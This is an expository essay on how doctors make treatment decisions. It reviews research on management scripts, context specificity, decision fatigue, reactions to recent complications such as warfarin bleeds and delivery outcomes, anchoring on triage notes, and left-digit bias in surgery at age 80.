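The same process can teach a doctor something false about a treatment. *Role of multidimensional factors in the diagnosis and treatment of tonsillopharyngitis* reports interviews with family doctors, many of whom thought that phenoxymethylpenicillin, an old narrow-spectrum penicillin, did not work against bacterial throat infections. If an antibiotic had failed in some of their patients, the doctors were very unlikely to prescribe it again, and they mostly turned to broad-spectrum drugs. But viruses cause many sore throats, and antibiotics don't cure those, so a doctor who doesn't know which patients had a virus can't tell whether the drug failed against bacteria or there was no bacterial infection to treat.

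### From one script per disease to several

Nearly all research on encapsulation concerns diagnosis. The best evidence on management comes from reports by trainees and their supervisors. A beginner's management script tends to cover a disease as a whole and follow a guideline. Parsons and colleagues quote a programme leader describing a trainee who ordered a CT scan for every patient with pancreatitis because that was what doctors did for pancreatitis. An experienced doctor, like the hypertension specialist, has several scripts for the same disease.

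Trainees in the focus groups told Parsons and colleagues that they had learned mostly by managing patients themselves, watching senior doctors and seeing the same problem in varied patients. Hearing seniors explain their reasoning helped. Formal teaching mostly dealt with diagnosis. The trainees named rigid hierarchy and lack of follow-up among the obstacles to learning. Missing follow-up probably matters more for management than for diagnosis. A scan can confirm a diagnosis the same day, but a doctor may need months to find out whether a treatment plan worked, and by then a trainee has often moved to another ward.

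### What doctors remember about a drug

Emily Abdoler and two colleagues asked 16 hospital physicians, some of them infectious disease specialists, to choose antibiotics for three written cases (pneumonia, a skin infection, and a urinary infection that had spread to the blood). The physicians described naming the syndrome, listing the microbes likely to cause it and then choosing a drug. To choose the drug, they drew on what the team called a therapy script, a doctor's stored knowledge of a particular drug. The scripts included 14 characteristics, such as side effects, cost, dosing and which bacteria the drug kills.

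In *How do pharmacists select antimicrobials?*, Gruenberg, Abdoler and colleagues repeated the study with 11 hospital pharmacists, who considered each drug's properties together with the patient's circumstances. One pharmacist avoided fluoroquinolone antibiotics for an 85-year-old woman because they can rupture tendons, especially in older people. Another ruled out drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm because the patient was taking methadone, which can do the same. A third preferred an antibiotic taken twice a day to one taken three times because the patient already took other medicines each morning and evening.

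The pharmacists went through the same three steps, but before naming the infection, some used the patient's allergies, other medicines or test results to rule out drugs. In Cook and colleagues' hypertension example, a pharmacist who did this would at least have had to decide whether the sulfa allergy mattered.

Physicians mentioned patients' preferences and how likely they were to come back. Pharmacists did not, perhaps because they had less direct contact with patients, but they did mention working with the rest of the team. People in different jobs seem to build somewhat different scripts for the same decision. The similarities are harder to interpret, because both groups worked at the same hospitals and the researchers began their analysis of the pharmacists with the categories they had drawn from the physicians.

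Gruenberg, Abdoler and MacDougall (2026) then interviewed 14 trainees for *Insights into Antimicrobial and Interprofessional Reasoning Processes Among Medical and Pharmacy Residents*. The trainees also followed the three steps, and they mentioned some considerations that the experienced clinicians had not. Trainees may therefore learn the steps early, and later experience may mainly change the knowledge they bring to each step.

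### Four ways of getting stuck

Parsons and colleagues found four patterns among their 15 struggling trainees, including limited management scripts and an inability to change course. One trainee with limited scripts told colleagues on the ward round that they would just continue what they were doing. In some cases, a trainee who was stuck could produce a plan once somebody else supplied the diagnosis, so the trainee had the knowledge but could not use it without help.

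One of the trainees who couldn't change course had a patient with a rising heart rate and rising lactate, which can mean the tissues are not getting enough oxygen. Nurses repeatedly told the trainee they were worried, but she did not adapt. Parsons and colleagues compare this pattern to anchoring and trace it to inflexible thinking rather than poorly organised knowledge.

The researchers call the third pattern impaired task triage and execution. One trainee had 15 minutes to see all his patients before the round. His programme leader said he might go in bed order instead of starting with the sickest child or the one who was ready to go home. This is hard to explain with management scripts as Cook and colleagues describe them, because a doctor can have a good script for every patient on the ward and still not know which patient to see first.

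In the fourth pattern, failure to calibrate, each decision was defensible but the trainee did too much or too little overall. One trainee raised nine problems with every clinic patient when her programme leader would have dealt with two or three, and she kept falling further behind. The leader described an "overall discomfort with letting good enough be". In at least one case, an earlier medical error seemed to have made an already cautious trainee more cautious.

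Most of the 15 trainees fitted more than one pattern. Programme leaders had often mistaken the problem for poor time management or communication, and colleagues sometimes hid it by doing the work themselves. None of the programmes had a formal curriculum for teaching management reasoning. Parsons and colleagues expect limited scripts to be most common early in training and poor calibration to appear later, when doctors make more risk decisions on their own. They could not test this because they heard only about trainees who had needed extra help.

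### Do more years mean better care?

*The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed 62 evaluations and found that doctors with more years in practice mostly gave worse care, which suggests that scripts don't only become richer with practice. In 32 evaluations, the more experienced doctors did worse on every measure, and in another 13 they did worse on some. Only two evaluations found that doctors simply got better with experience on some or all measures, and two more found that they improved and then declined.

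The standard of comparison explains part of this result. Most of the evaluations tested doctors' knowledge or checked whether they followed current guidelines, which recent graduates have just learned. An older doctor who departed from a guideline for a good reason, as Tomás's doctor might have done for a man with a failing heart, would have lost marks. The evaluations also mostly compared doctors of different generations at one time, so they cannot show whether individual doctors got worse or whether each generation trained under different rules.

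In *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (2017), Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues analysed deaths after about 737,000 hospital admissions of patients aged 65 or over. The patients were treated by nearly 19,000 hospitalists, doctors who specialise in hospital care. Hospitalists usually work in shifts, so a patient's doctor depends largely on who is on duty. After adjustment, 10.8% of patients whose doctor was under 40 died within 30 days, compared with 12.1% of those whose doctor was 60 or over. If the doctor's age caused the difference, having a doctor from the older group led to about one extra death for every 77 patients. But among doctors who treated large numbers of patients, the researchers found no link between age and deaths.

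Surgeons showed the opposite trend. In *Age and sex of surgeons and mortality of older surgical patients*, Tsugawa, Jena and colleagues (2018) found that 6.6% of patients who had major unplanned operations died if the surgeon was under 40, compared with 6.3% if the surgeon was 60 or over. The gap is small, and surgeons with poor results may have stopped operating before they reached 60. Experience may also help surgeons because they keep practising the manual skills that operations require and often learn within days whether an operation went well.

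A hospitalist's knowledge of treatments can go out of date without any such signal. Doctors were long taught that beta blockers, which slow the heart and weaken its beat, were dangerous for patients with heart failure. In 1999 two large trials, CIBIS-II and MERIT-HF, found that adding a beta blocker cut deaths by about a third. A doctor who had learned the old rule could not easily have learned from experience that it was wrong. Some patients feel worse in their first weeks on the drug, which seems to confirm the rule, and the drop in deaths is visible only when researchers compare large groups over months.

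The old script would still have come to mind quickly, as a Type 1 default. The parts of an outdated script still fit together, so a doctor has no reason to doubt it until they learn of the change by reading or from a colleague. Busy doctors may hear of more changes, which would fit the result for hospitalists with many patients. Alternatively, doctors who keep up with the field may be the ones who stay busy.

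### The same illness in different circumstances

Some of the trainees who couldn't change course did adequately on cardiology rotations, where they could follow protocols, but struggled in intensive care and general medicine. Some who couldn't set priorities on a crowded ward managed better in outpatient clinics. This fits the 1978 finding by Elstein and colleagues that a qualified doctor's performance on one case did not predict performance on another. Later researchers found the same for cases within one specialty. An examiner therefore needs many cases to judge a doctor.

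A doctor may do better on some cases than others because they know more about some diseases. Context specificity is more puzzling, because the doctor's performance differs even when the medical problem is alike. Steven Durning and his colleagues explain it with situated cognition, the theory that people's thinking depends on where they are, who they are with and how they interact. This fits fairly easily with script theory, because some of the cues that activate a script come from the doctor's surroundings.

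In *The impact of selected contextual factors on experts' clinical reasoning performance*, Durning, Artino and colleagues (2012) kept the medical content the same and changed the context. The changes affected even expert physicians, although they seemed to affect diagnosis more than treatment.

Konopasky, Artino and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding context specificity*, tested the idea more carefully with 39 physicians, from new graduates to doctors with 24 years in practice. Each physician watched two videos of clinic visits, one about unstable angina (chest pain that can precede a heart attack) and one about new diabetes, and one of the two contained distractions. When the angina video had distractions, the patient told the story in a roundabout way and suggested a wrong diagnosis. When the diabetes video had them, the patient spoke little English and questioned the doctor's credentials.

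Physicians averaged 77% on the angina case without the distractions and 55% with them. The distractions made no significant difference on the diabetes case. Years of experience did not affect the scores on either case. The physicians reported about the same mental effort with and without distractions, which is evidence against the idea that the distractions simply overload the mind.

The split result is hard to interpret because each disease had its own distractions. Perhaps the diagnosis of unstable angina is more easily disrupted, or perhaps a patient's wrong suggestion does more harm than a patient's doubts. Unlike a question about the doctor's credentials, a wrong suggestion is also evidence about the illness, though bad evidence. Konopasky and colleagues also asked for management plans but reported only the answers about diagnosis.

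In *On context specificity and management reasoning*, Boyle, Walters and colleagues (2025) had 20 senior medical students go through two simulated ten-minute consultations with identical clinical content, one of which included distractions. The students averaged 5.48 on management without distractions and 3.5 with them. Their scores for the leading diagnosis also fell, from 0.88 to 0.58, so some of the poor management may have followed from a wrong diagnosis.

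Sutton, Collen and colleagues (2025), in *Does management reasoning display context specificity?*, tracked the sleep of 17 trainees and asked them to think aloud about treatment after watching videos. The researchers counted 33 signs of disorganised knowledge after videos with distractions and 18 after videos without them, but about as many signs of organised knowledge either way. Sleep made no difference, but trainees on outpatient rotations slept only 25 minutes more than those on inpatient rotations, so the study could hardly test the effect of exhaustion. Durning is an author of all four experimental papers, and no independent group has repeated these results for management reasoning.

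### When the setting should change the plan

If two patients have the same disease, a doctor who diagnoses them differently because of their manner has made a mistake. The same reasoning does not hold for management, as Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, show with a single finding. A scan of a hospital patient happens to reveal a 2 cm nodule in the upper part of a lung. A nodule of that size in that place has a high chance of being cancer, and four plans could be right:

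| Patient's situation | Suitable plan |
|---|---|
| Unlikely to return after leaving hospital | Biopsy now |
| Treated in a health system that can organise follow-up | Scheduled biopsy as an outpatient |
| Reluctant to have an invasive procedure | PET scan, which shows how active the tissue is |
| Limited life expectancy | Repeated scans to see whether it grows |

A doctor who ordered the same biopsy for all four patients would be consistent and often wrong, like the trainee with one plan for pancreatitis. A doctor therefore has to let some facts about the setting change the plan, but not others. One rough test is whether the doctor could give the fact to the patient as a reason. A doctor can say, "I'd like to do the biopsy today because you live a long way off," but would not say, "I chose this because you asked where I trained." A patient's poor English is a good reason to call an interpreter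 but a bad reason to choose a different drug.

This makes ordinary variation in treatment hard to interpret. When doctors treat similar patients differently, a researcher needs to know which facts led to the difference, and medical records often omit them. Time of day is useful to study because a doctor could hardly defend it as a reason to prescribe an antibiotic for an ordinary cough.

### Tired doctors and antibiotics

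*Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics* (Linder and colleagues, 2014) covered nearly 22,000 visits for acute respiratory infections to 204 primary care clinicians, who worked in four-hour morning and afternoon sessions. After adjustment, the odds that a patient received an antibiotic were 1.01 times as high in the second hour of a session as in the first, 1.14 times as high in the third and 1.26 times as high in the fourth. If 42 in 100 patients got an antibiotic in the first hour, about 48 in 100 would in the fourth.

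Linder and colleagues suggested decision fatigue as an explanation, meaning that making one decision after another wears people down until they take the easy option. Prescribing is often easier than explaining to a worried patient why an antibiotic won't help. But the clinicians may also have been running late by the fourth hour, which would give them the same reason to prescribe even if they weren't tired. Patients who come later may also differ in ways the records don't show.

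A much stricter test, *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025), found no sign of decision fatigue among nurses at a national telephone advice service, who judge how urgently each caller needs care. Because the nurses worked shifts, callers reached fresher or more tired nurses more or less by chance. The researchers stated in advance that they expected tired nurses to rate calls as more urgent and to fall back more often on their own usual rating. In every main test, the data were at least 22 times more probable if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

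This result makes it unlikely that decision fatigue is a general law of repeated decisions in healthcare. It is weaker evidence against the antibiotic study, because the nurses were doing different work. A family doctor at the end of a session may have a patient who wants a prescription and a waiting room that is filling up, and prescribing satisfies the patient and saves time. A nurse does not finish the queue any sooner by rating a call as more urgent than it is.

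## How a recent case or complication changes the next decision

Hospital records suggest that doctors sometimes keep a patient off a drug because the last person they gave it to had a bleed. The usual explanation is availability, one of the three heuristics that Tversky and Kahneman described.

A doctor may remember a patient's bad outcome because it was recent and upsetting. When the next patient with the same problem arrives, the doctor would recall that outcome along with the usual options from their management script. Few doctors know the exact rate of each complication, so they judge the risk partly by how easily they can think of an example. The risk would now feel higher, and the doctor may choose a different option although nothing about the new patient calls for it.

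In 1985 the physician Alvan Feinstein proposed a different explanation, the "chagrin factor", in which doctors avoid the choice they would most regret if it went wrong. A doctor can dread an outcome and still estimate its probability correctly. Records contain decisions but not estimates, so they rarely show whether a doctor misjudged the probability or was avoiding regret.

Researchers cannot assign complications to patients at random, so they use natural experiments, which rely on something that already varies by chance. Here, it is whether a patient arrives shortly before or shortly after another patient's bad outcome.

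### A bleed and a stroke

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that allows clots to form in the heart, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Warfarin makes blood clot less easily, which prevents many of these strokes but sometimes causes serious bleeding. A doctor may therefore see one patient bleed while taking warfarin and another have a stroke without it. *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues, 2006) compared how each event affected the doctor's later warfarin prescribing.

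The study began with 116,200 patients aged 66 or over whom Ontario hospitals had admitted with atrial fibrillation between 1994 and 2002. For each major bleed, the researchers used billing claims to identify the doctor who provided most of the patient's heart care. They then selected that doctor's last other patient with atrial fibrillation in the 90 days before the bleed and the first in the 90 days after it. This gave them 530 doctors, each with one patient before the bleed and one after. Because the study compared each doctor's decisions before and after the bleed, lasting differences between doctors, such as a general dislike of risk, cannot explain the result.

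The share of patients who received warfarin fell from 48.5% before the bleed to 41.9% after it. The team repeated the analysis for strokes, with 704 doctors, and for patients the doctors treated later in the year. The table gives the odds of receiving warfarin relative to the odds before the event, adjusted for the patient's risks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Days after the event | After a bleed on warfarin | After a stroke without warfarin |
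|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 0.79 (0.62–1.00) | 0.95 (0.75–1.19) |
| 91–180 | 0.60 (0.46–0.79) | 1.05 (0.82–1.34) |
| 181–270 | 0.61 (0.46–0.81) | 1.22 (0.96–1.55) |
| 271–360 | 0.72 (0.54–0.97) | 1.23 (0.96–1.58) |

The odds ratio of 0.60 in the second row corresponds to a fall from 48% of patients to about 36%. The effect may be smaller in the first three months because some doctors had not yet heard about the bleed. Neither event should affect prescriptions for ACE inhibitors, which treat heart conditions and high blood pressure, and these did not change significantly.

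Patients' strokes had no clear effect on warfarin prescribing, but the study could reliably detect only a rise of about 30% or more in the odds. Doctors may have prescribed somewhat more warfarin toward the end of the year following a patient's stroke. They are unlikely to have responded as strongly to strokes as to bleeds, at least in the middle months, when the response to bleeds was strongest.

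Choudhry and colleagues did not track whether the later patients were harmed. More than nine in ten were at high risk of stroke under the guidelines of the time, so some who went without warfarin probably had strokes it would have prevented.

Doctors reacted much less when the procedure was a colonoscopy, a bowel examination that US doctors use to screen for cancer. Keating and colleagues (2017) followed 30,704 US doctors, mostly in primary care. When a colonoscopy caused a serious bleed or a perforation in one patient, the doctor's other patients had 2.1% fewer colonoscopies in the second quarter afterwards, and the number then recovered. The delay probably reflects the wait between a referral and the procedure.

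### The next delivery

Childbirth presents physicians with two unusually clear alternatives, vaginal delivery and caesarean section. In *Heuristics in the delivery room* (*Science*, 2021), the health economist Manasvini Singh asked whether complications in one delivery affected how the same physician delivered the next woman's baby. She analysed 86,345 deliveries by 231 physicians at two academic hospitals over 21 years, according to her university, UMass Amherst.

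After a vaginal delivery with complications, the physician's next patient was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more likely to have a caesarean, depending on how Singh set up the statistical model. After a caesarean with complications, the next patient was 0.6 to 2.4 points more likely to deliver vaginally. Patients follow one another by chance, so one woman's complications should not affect how the next gives birth.

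The effect was brief. *Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room* (Li and Colby, 2021), a commentary on the study, reports that only the most recent delivery mattered, not the second, third or fourth before it. The effect was slightly larger when the two deliveries were less than 20 hours apart and disappeared when they were more than 72 hours apart. It was also larger when complications were more numerous or more severe.

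Singh compares the pattern to what psychologists call win-stay/lose-shift, repeating a choice until it turns out badly and then switching. Doctors also seem to repeat their recent choices in ordinary work. Jin, Tang and colleagues, in *Path dependency in physician decisions*, found that emergency physicians' treatment decisions for successive patients were positively correlated, more strongly when the physician was tired or less experienced.

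Li and Colby suggest that a physician who is uneasy after a bad vaginal delivery may look harder for signs that the next woman needs a caesarean and order tests that could reveal them. The notes would then contain a medical reason for the operation, which the physician would sincerely believe.

Singh found evidence of harm, which the warfarin study did not look for. When a physician switched delivery methods after a complicated delivery, the next mother or her baby was more likely to die than when the switch followed an uncomplicated one. The next mother was also less likely to go straight home and had more outpatient visits afterwards. Li and Colby describe these effects as small.

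In The Conversation's *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions*, Singh estimates that the habit leads to as many as 23 potentially inappropriate caesareans and 50 potentially inappropriate vaginal deliveries a year at each hospital. These figures look too high, because Singh seems to have assumed that every delivery follows a complicated one. The two hospitals averaged about 2,060 deliveries a year each, and applying the largest effects, 1.1 and 2.4 percentage points, to all of them gives about 23 and 49.

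### A clot in the lung

The third natural experiment concerns a doctor's correct diagnosis of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung. It can kill, and it often causes no symptom more specific than shortness of breath. Doctors look for it with a blood test called D-dimer, a CT scan of the chest, or both. Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, examined 416,720 visits for shortness of breath to 7,370 physicians at 104 US Veterans Affairs hospitals.

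On average, physicians tested 9.0% of these patients. In the ten days after diagnosing an embolism, a physician's testing rate was 1.4 percentage points higher than in the ten days before, an increase of about 15%. The timing of an embolism among a physician's patients is largely luck, and the later patients were no older or visibly sicker than the earlier ones. Physicians did not change how often they tested for embolism after diagnosing a collapsed lung, and they did not order more thyroid tests or hand X-rays after diagnosing an embolism. Fear of lawsuits is a weaker explanation here than elsewhere, because patients cannot sue Veterans Affairs physicians personally for malpractice.

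Ly found no significant increase in any ten-day period after the first, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. A second comparison suggests that the effect lasted longer than ten days. Over the 60 days after the diagnosis, testing was 0.87 points higher than in the 60 days before. If testing had risen by 1.4 points for ten days and then returned to normal, the average increase over the 60 days would have been only about 0.23 points. The two comparisons use different baselines, so this is not conclusive.

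The study cannot show whether the extra scans left patients worse off. They expose people to radiation and false alarms, but physicians who had been testing too few patients would have caught clots they used to miss. Ly could not compare how often the tests found a clot before and after, because the period before, by definition, contains no diagnosed embolism.

### How far one more case should move a doctor

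To call any of these reactions excessive, one needs to know how large a reasonable reaction would be. Bayes' rule gives an answer for a simple case. Suppose a doctor has given a treatment to *n* patients, *k* of whom had a certain complication, and the next patient has it too. If the doctor's own cases are the only evidence and each counts equally, then:

estimated risk before = k ÷ n

estimated risk after = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1)

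If nine of a doctor's 300 warfarin patients have had a major bleed, the estimated risk is 9 ÷ 300, or 3.0%. If the next patient has one, the estimate rises to 10 ÷ 301, or 3.3%. A doctor who also knows the results of trials with thousands of patients should change the estimate even less.

Choudhry and colleagues found that prescribing fell by about 12 patients in every 100, a quarter of those who would otherwise have received warfarin. An extra 0.3 percentage points of bleeding risk could justify that only if it was enough to change the decision for that whole quarter. That is hard to believe because nearly all the patients were at high risk of stroke, although doctors were already withholding warfarin from half of such patients and may have considered many of them borderline. The latest bleed would have to count as much as ten ordinary ones to double the doctor's estimate of the risk from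 3% to 6%.

Evidence from drug prescribing suggests that doctors weight some cases more heavily than others. In *Predictably Non-Bayesian*, Camacho, Donkers and Stremersch (2011) fitted real prescriptions with a learning model that let some patients' results count for more than others'. Results from patients whom the doctor had switched to an equivalent drug counted considerably more than results from patients who had stayed on theirs. This slowed the doctors' learning and their adoption of a new treatment.

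By the same calculation, the size of the emergency physicians' reaction was reasonable, at least for a physician who relied only on personal experience. About 1.2% of Ly's patients had an embolism, so a physician who has seen 400 people with shortness of breath might have found five. Because there are so few earlier cases, a sixth raises the estimate from 1.25% to 1.5%, an increase of a fifth. Testing rose by 15%.

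A reasonable reaction should also have lasted, because the estimate would return to 1.25% only after about 80 more patients without an embolism. The average physician in the study saw about 57 patients with shortness of breath in two and a half years. The physicians may have been updating in this way if testing stayed higher for months, but not if it really returned to normal after ten days.

### When the last case is good evidence

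Doctors should learn from their patients, so some reaction to a bad outcome is appropriate. *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes* (Currie, MacLeod and Musen, 2025) models a doctor who chooses the more intensive option when the signs of need pass a threshold. That threshold depends partly on how common the doctor believes high-risk patients are. A doctor who comes to think they are more common should lower the threshold. This belief most affects the decisions of doctors with less diagnostic skill, because they learn less from the patient in front of them.

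A recent case is sometimes useful evidence about the next one. If two children at one school have had whooping cough, a doctor should suspect it sooner in a third who is coughing. Li and Colby accept that switching delivery method after a bad delivery would make sense if the next woman closely resembled the last, but women who deliver in succession usually aren't that similar. Singh also concedes that ordering more tests after missing a diagnosis can be an improvement if the doctor had been ordering too few.

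Learning could explain why doctors prescribed less warfarin for most of a year after a bleed. Availability explains this less easily, since a vivid memory should fade. But learning does not explain why strokes affected prescribing less reliably than bleeds did. A stroke in an untreated patient is also evidence, and it should have pushed doctors towards warfarin about as reliably as a bleed pushed them away. Regret explains this better, if doctors blame themselves for a bleed their prescription caused but blame the disease for a stroke.

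The delivery results are the hardest to explain as learning. If the risks are stable, a complication four deliveries ago is as informative as one yesterday, yet only the latest delivery affected the next decision. In *What Passed is Past?*, an earlier analysis of the labour ward and intensive care, Singh (2019) also found that physicians stepped up treatment equally after expected and unexpected bad outcomes. Physicians who were learning should have reacted more to the unexpected ones, because expected outcomes provide little new information.

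Doctors also react to events that contain almost no information about the next patient. *Challenging Encounters and Within-Physician Practice Variability* (Chodick, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) studied 5,368 visits in which Israeli primary care doctors saw a patient newly diagnosed with cancer. It compared the visits that followed with the same doctor's visits at similar times in other years. For about an hour after seeing the cancer patient, the share of visits in which doctors ordered tests rose by 1.2 percentage points, from a base of 27.4%. Some of the extra tests were unrelated to cancer. The additional testing may not have been wasteful, since it brought the doctors closer to what their colleagues would have ordered.

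Lawsuits have a similar but longer effect. Fang, Li and Xiang (*Fear and Defensive Medicine*, 2025) found that after a malpractice suit, doctors in a Chinese city turned away high-risk patients, operated less and ordered more tests, with no improvement in patients' outcomes. The changes lasted less than ten weeks and were about the same whether the hospital won or lost. This suggests that the doctors weren't learning which treatments were unsafe, because the verdict should then have affected their response.

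Comparing doctors by experience is another way to tell learning from overreaction. By the formula above, a doctor with few past cases should adjust more after a bad outcome than one with many. The colonoscopy results fit this pattern, because only the younger half of Keating's doctors reduced their referrals. Chodick and colleagues found no difference by experience. In the delivery rooms, more experienced physicians switched more often after a complication, which is the opposite of what we would expect from learning.

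## When one early cue outweighs the rest of the case

A doctor who has just seen a bad complication may let it influence the next case, where it is irrelevant. Relevant facts can also mislead a doctor who gives one of them far more weight than the others. In anchoring, that fact is usually the first one the doctor learns. Tufts Medicine warns in its teaching material on clinical reasoning that confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks, can make anchoring much worse.

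Script theory offers a possible explanation. Once a striking fact has brought one script to mind, the doctor is likely to count findings in its favour even when they fit other diseases too. If a competing script never comes to mind, nobody looks for the finding that would tell the two apart. The gallstone patient's fever was easy to notice, but some diseases have no obvious sign and show up only when somebody orders the right test.

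Good doctors also normally rely on a few facts. Irvine et al. (2024), in *Expert decision making in clinicians*, observed experts and trainees on an acute medical unit in the UK. In most decisions, the experts picked out key facts from a large amount of information, and usually only one solution came to mind. They then consciously checked whether it would work, partly by how they felt about it. An early cue is therefore most harmful when it is misleading and the doctor doesn't notice this during the check.

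### Three letters in a triage note

Heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid can collect in the lungs, causes shortness of breath. So does pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, which Ly had studied two years earlier. A patient with known heart failure who arrives short of breath fits both scripts.

In the emergency departments of US Veterans Affairs hospitals, a nurse records the reason for each visit before the physician sees the patient. For a breathless patient with heart failure, the nurse may write "SOB" (shortness of breath) or "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath/congestive heart failure). Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, asked whether mentioning heart failure in this note changed what physicians did. They analysed 108,019 visits between 2011 and 2018 by breathless patients with diagnosed heart failure.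 The nurse's note mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of these visits.

The results in the table are adjusted for age, severity of heart failure, previous clots, recent surgery and other risks. The analysis in effect compared patients who had the same physician.

| | Note mentioned heart failure | Note did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average wait for that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
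| BNP blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days, including those above | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Physicians tested less for a clot and more for heart failure, the explanation in the note. The BNP test may have strengthened a mistaken belief that heart failure was the cause, because the result is often high in long-standing heart failure and a large clot can raise it too.

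The last row is the basis for calling this a bias. If the note had been a good reason to test less, patients whose notes mentioned heart failure should have had fewer clots than the others, but they had about as many. The estimate is imprecise, but even at the low end of its 95% confidence interval, their rate would have been only about a fifth lower, while testing was a third lower. This reasoning assumes that a clot present during the visit kept causing symptoms until someone found it.

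JournalFeed's *Anchoring does triage information bias our workup* points out that nurses did not write "CHF" at random. Of the patients whose notes mentioned heart failure, 43.6% had been hospitalized for it in the previous year, compared with 25.5% of the others. For someone with repeated flare-ups, another flare-up is a sensible first guess. Some of the tests counted as clot tests, such as a chest CT scan, also have other uses. Ly and colleagues got similar results when they matched patients more closely, but the records they used did not show everything a nurse or physician might notice, such as swollen legs or coughed-up blood.

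The cue may also have come from the patient. Someone who thinks "it's my heart failure again" will probably tell both the nurse and the physician, and the physician may be anchoring on the patient's words. Ly and colleagues could not rule this out. They suggest giving physicians the symptoms without the suspected diagnosis, but changing the triage note would do little if the patient then tells the physician the same diagnosis.

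Even if the label caused the whole difference, it delayed only about seven diagnoses over eight years at 104 hospitals. When the note did not mention heart failure, physicians still diagnosed only about a fifth of the eventual clots during the visit, so most late diagnoses had other causes. The study could not show whether the delays harmed anyone.

### Just before and just after a birthday

Researchers have a cleaner test when the cue is a patient's age. Surgical risk rises gradually with age and hardly changes in two weeks. Chance largely decides whether a patient has a heart attack just before or just after turning 80, so the two groups should be almost equally healthy, even though the first digit of their age differs. If treatment changes suddenly at the birthday, the likely cause is how people respond to the number.

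This works only if nothing else changes on that day. A 65th birthday would be a poor choice in the United States because most Americans become eligible for Medicare, the public insurance programme, at 65. *Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (Olenski, Zimerman and colleagues, 2020) used the 80th birthday, since guidelines did not advise fewer operations from that age. In bypass surgery, a surgeon uses a vessel from elsewhere in the body to route blood around a blocked artery. The operation may lengthen life, but it carries a risk of early complications and a long recovery, so doctors tend to be cautious with patients who seem frail.

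Among Medicare patients hospitalized with heart attacks between 2006 and 2012, 7.0% of those admitted in the two weeks before their 80th birthday had coronary bypass surgery, compared with 5.3% of those admitted in the two weeks after it. The researchers found no such gap around the 77th, 78th, 79th, 81st, 82nd or 83rd birthdays, so birthdays in general do not explain it.

They attribute the fall to left-digit bias, the tendency to sort numbers by their first digit, which is why shops charge $4.99. Shurtz (2022), in *Heuristic thinking in the workplace*, expresses the idea as a formula:

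perceived age = 10 × first digit + (1 − θ) × remaining years and months

Here θ measures inattention, from 0 for a doctor who notices the patient's full age to 1 for a doctor who notices only the decade. If θ is 0.5, a patient aged 79 years and 11 months seems about 75, and a month later seems 80. By contrast, the month before the 79th birthday adds only two weeks to the perceived age.

The drop in bypass operations cannot explain all of the rise in deaths. Deaths within 30 days rose by 2.1 percentage points, from 17.7% before the birthday to 19.8% after it, while operations fell by only 1.7 points. Even if every patient who missed an operation had died for lack of it, deaths would have risen by only 1.7 points. Chance, less treatment of other kinds or unrecorded differences between the patients must account for the rest.

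The groups also differed in size. Hospitals admitted 5,036 patients in the two weeks after the birthday, about 14% more than the 4,426 admitted in the two weeks before, when the numbers should have been nearly equal. If the later period included the birthday itself, that would explain about half of the difference. The groups had similar recorded characteristics, but if the extra patients were poor candidates for surgery in ways the records missed, they would have lowered the later group's surgery rate. With 4,426 patients, the same 265 operations would have given a rate of 6.0% instead of 5.3%.

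The birthday comparison also cannot show which surgery rate was better. Donald Redelmeier, a professor of medicine in Toronto, told Boodman (2020, *How the psychology of a $4.99 price tag*) that there may have been too much surgery before the birthday or too little after it. George Tolis, a heart surgeon, wanted to know whether the patients who did not have surgery had ever seen a surgeon. If they had not, whoever decided against referring them took the shortcut. The patients could also have taken it themselves, since people may think of themselves differently once they are 80.

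A study of pancreatic cancer suggests that patients do play a part. *Age-Based Left-Digit Bias in the Treatment of Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma* (Luo, Ozed-Williams and colleagues, 2026) found that 50.3% of 79-year-olds and 45.1% of 80-year-olds received chemotherapy, while 14% of the younger group and 18% of the older group refused it. Refusals could account for most of the gap if those last percentages refer to all patients, or about half if they refer only to untreated ones. The study is weaker than a comparison of patients whose ages differ by weeks, because the database gave ages only in whole years. One statistical test for a sudden drop at 80 was significant, but a more cautious one was not.

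Luo and colleagues found no sudden drop at 60 or 70, although left-digit bias should produce one at every new decade if treatment depends on perceived age. Perhaps 80 matters because doctors and patients have a separate idea of what someone in their eighties can tolerate. Doctors would then be using a script for very old patients, in which caution is the default.

### When the shortcut helps

The economist Stephen Coussens, who also worked on the bypass study, had earlier studied emergency patients around their 40th birthday. Boodman reports that patients who had just turned 40 were much more likely than those about to turn 40 to get certain blood tests for heart disease. According to Shurtz, they were also 20% more likely to be diagnosed with ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart, and physicians missed fewer cases among them.

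Physicians were probably testing too few patients just under 40, since they found more heart disease and missed less of it among patients a few weeks older. The sudden rise in testing at 40 is still arbitrary, but it moved physicians in the right direction. Researchers can judge these decisions because a missed heart problem may show up later. They have no similar check for bypass surgery at 80, because a patient who dies after an operation or without one might have died either way.

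Shurtz looked for the same effect in ordinary clinics in the Jerusalem area, around birthdays that end in zero. Among patients seeing a physician they usually hadn't met before, often for something urgent, the share who got a blood test, urine test or X-ray was 4.5 percentage points higher in the month after such a birthday than in the month before. That is a large rise, given a usual share of about 12%. The share hardly changed among patients seeing their own doctor. The extra tests did not measurably change treatment.

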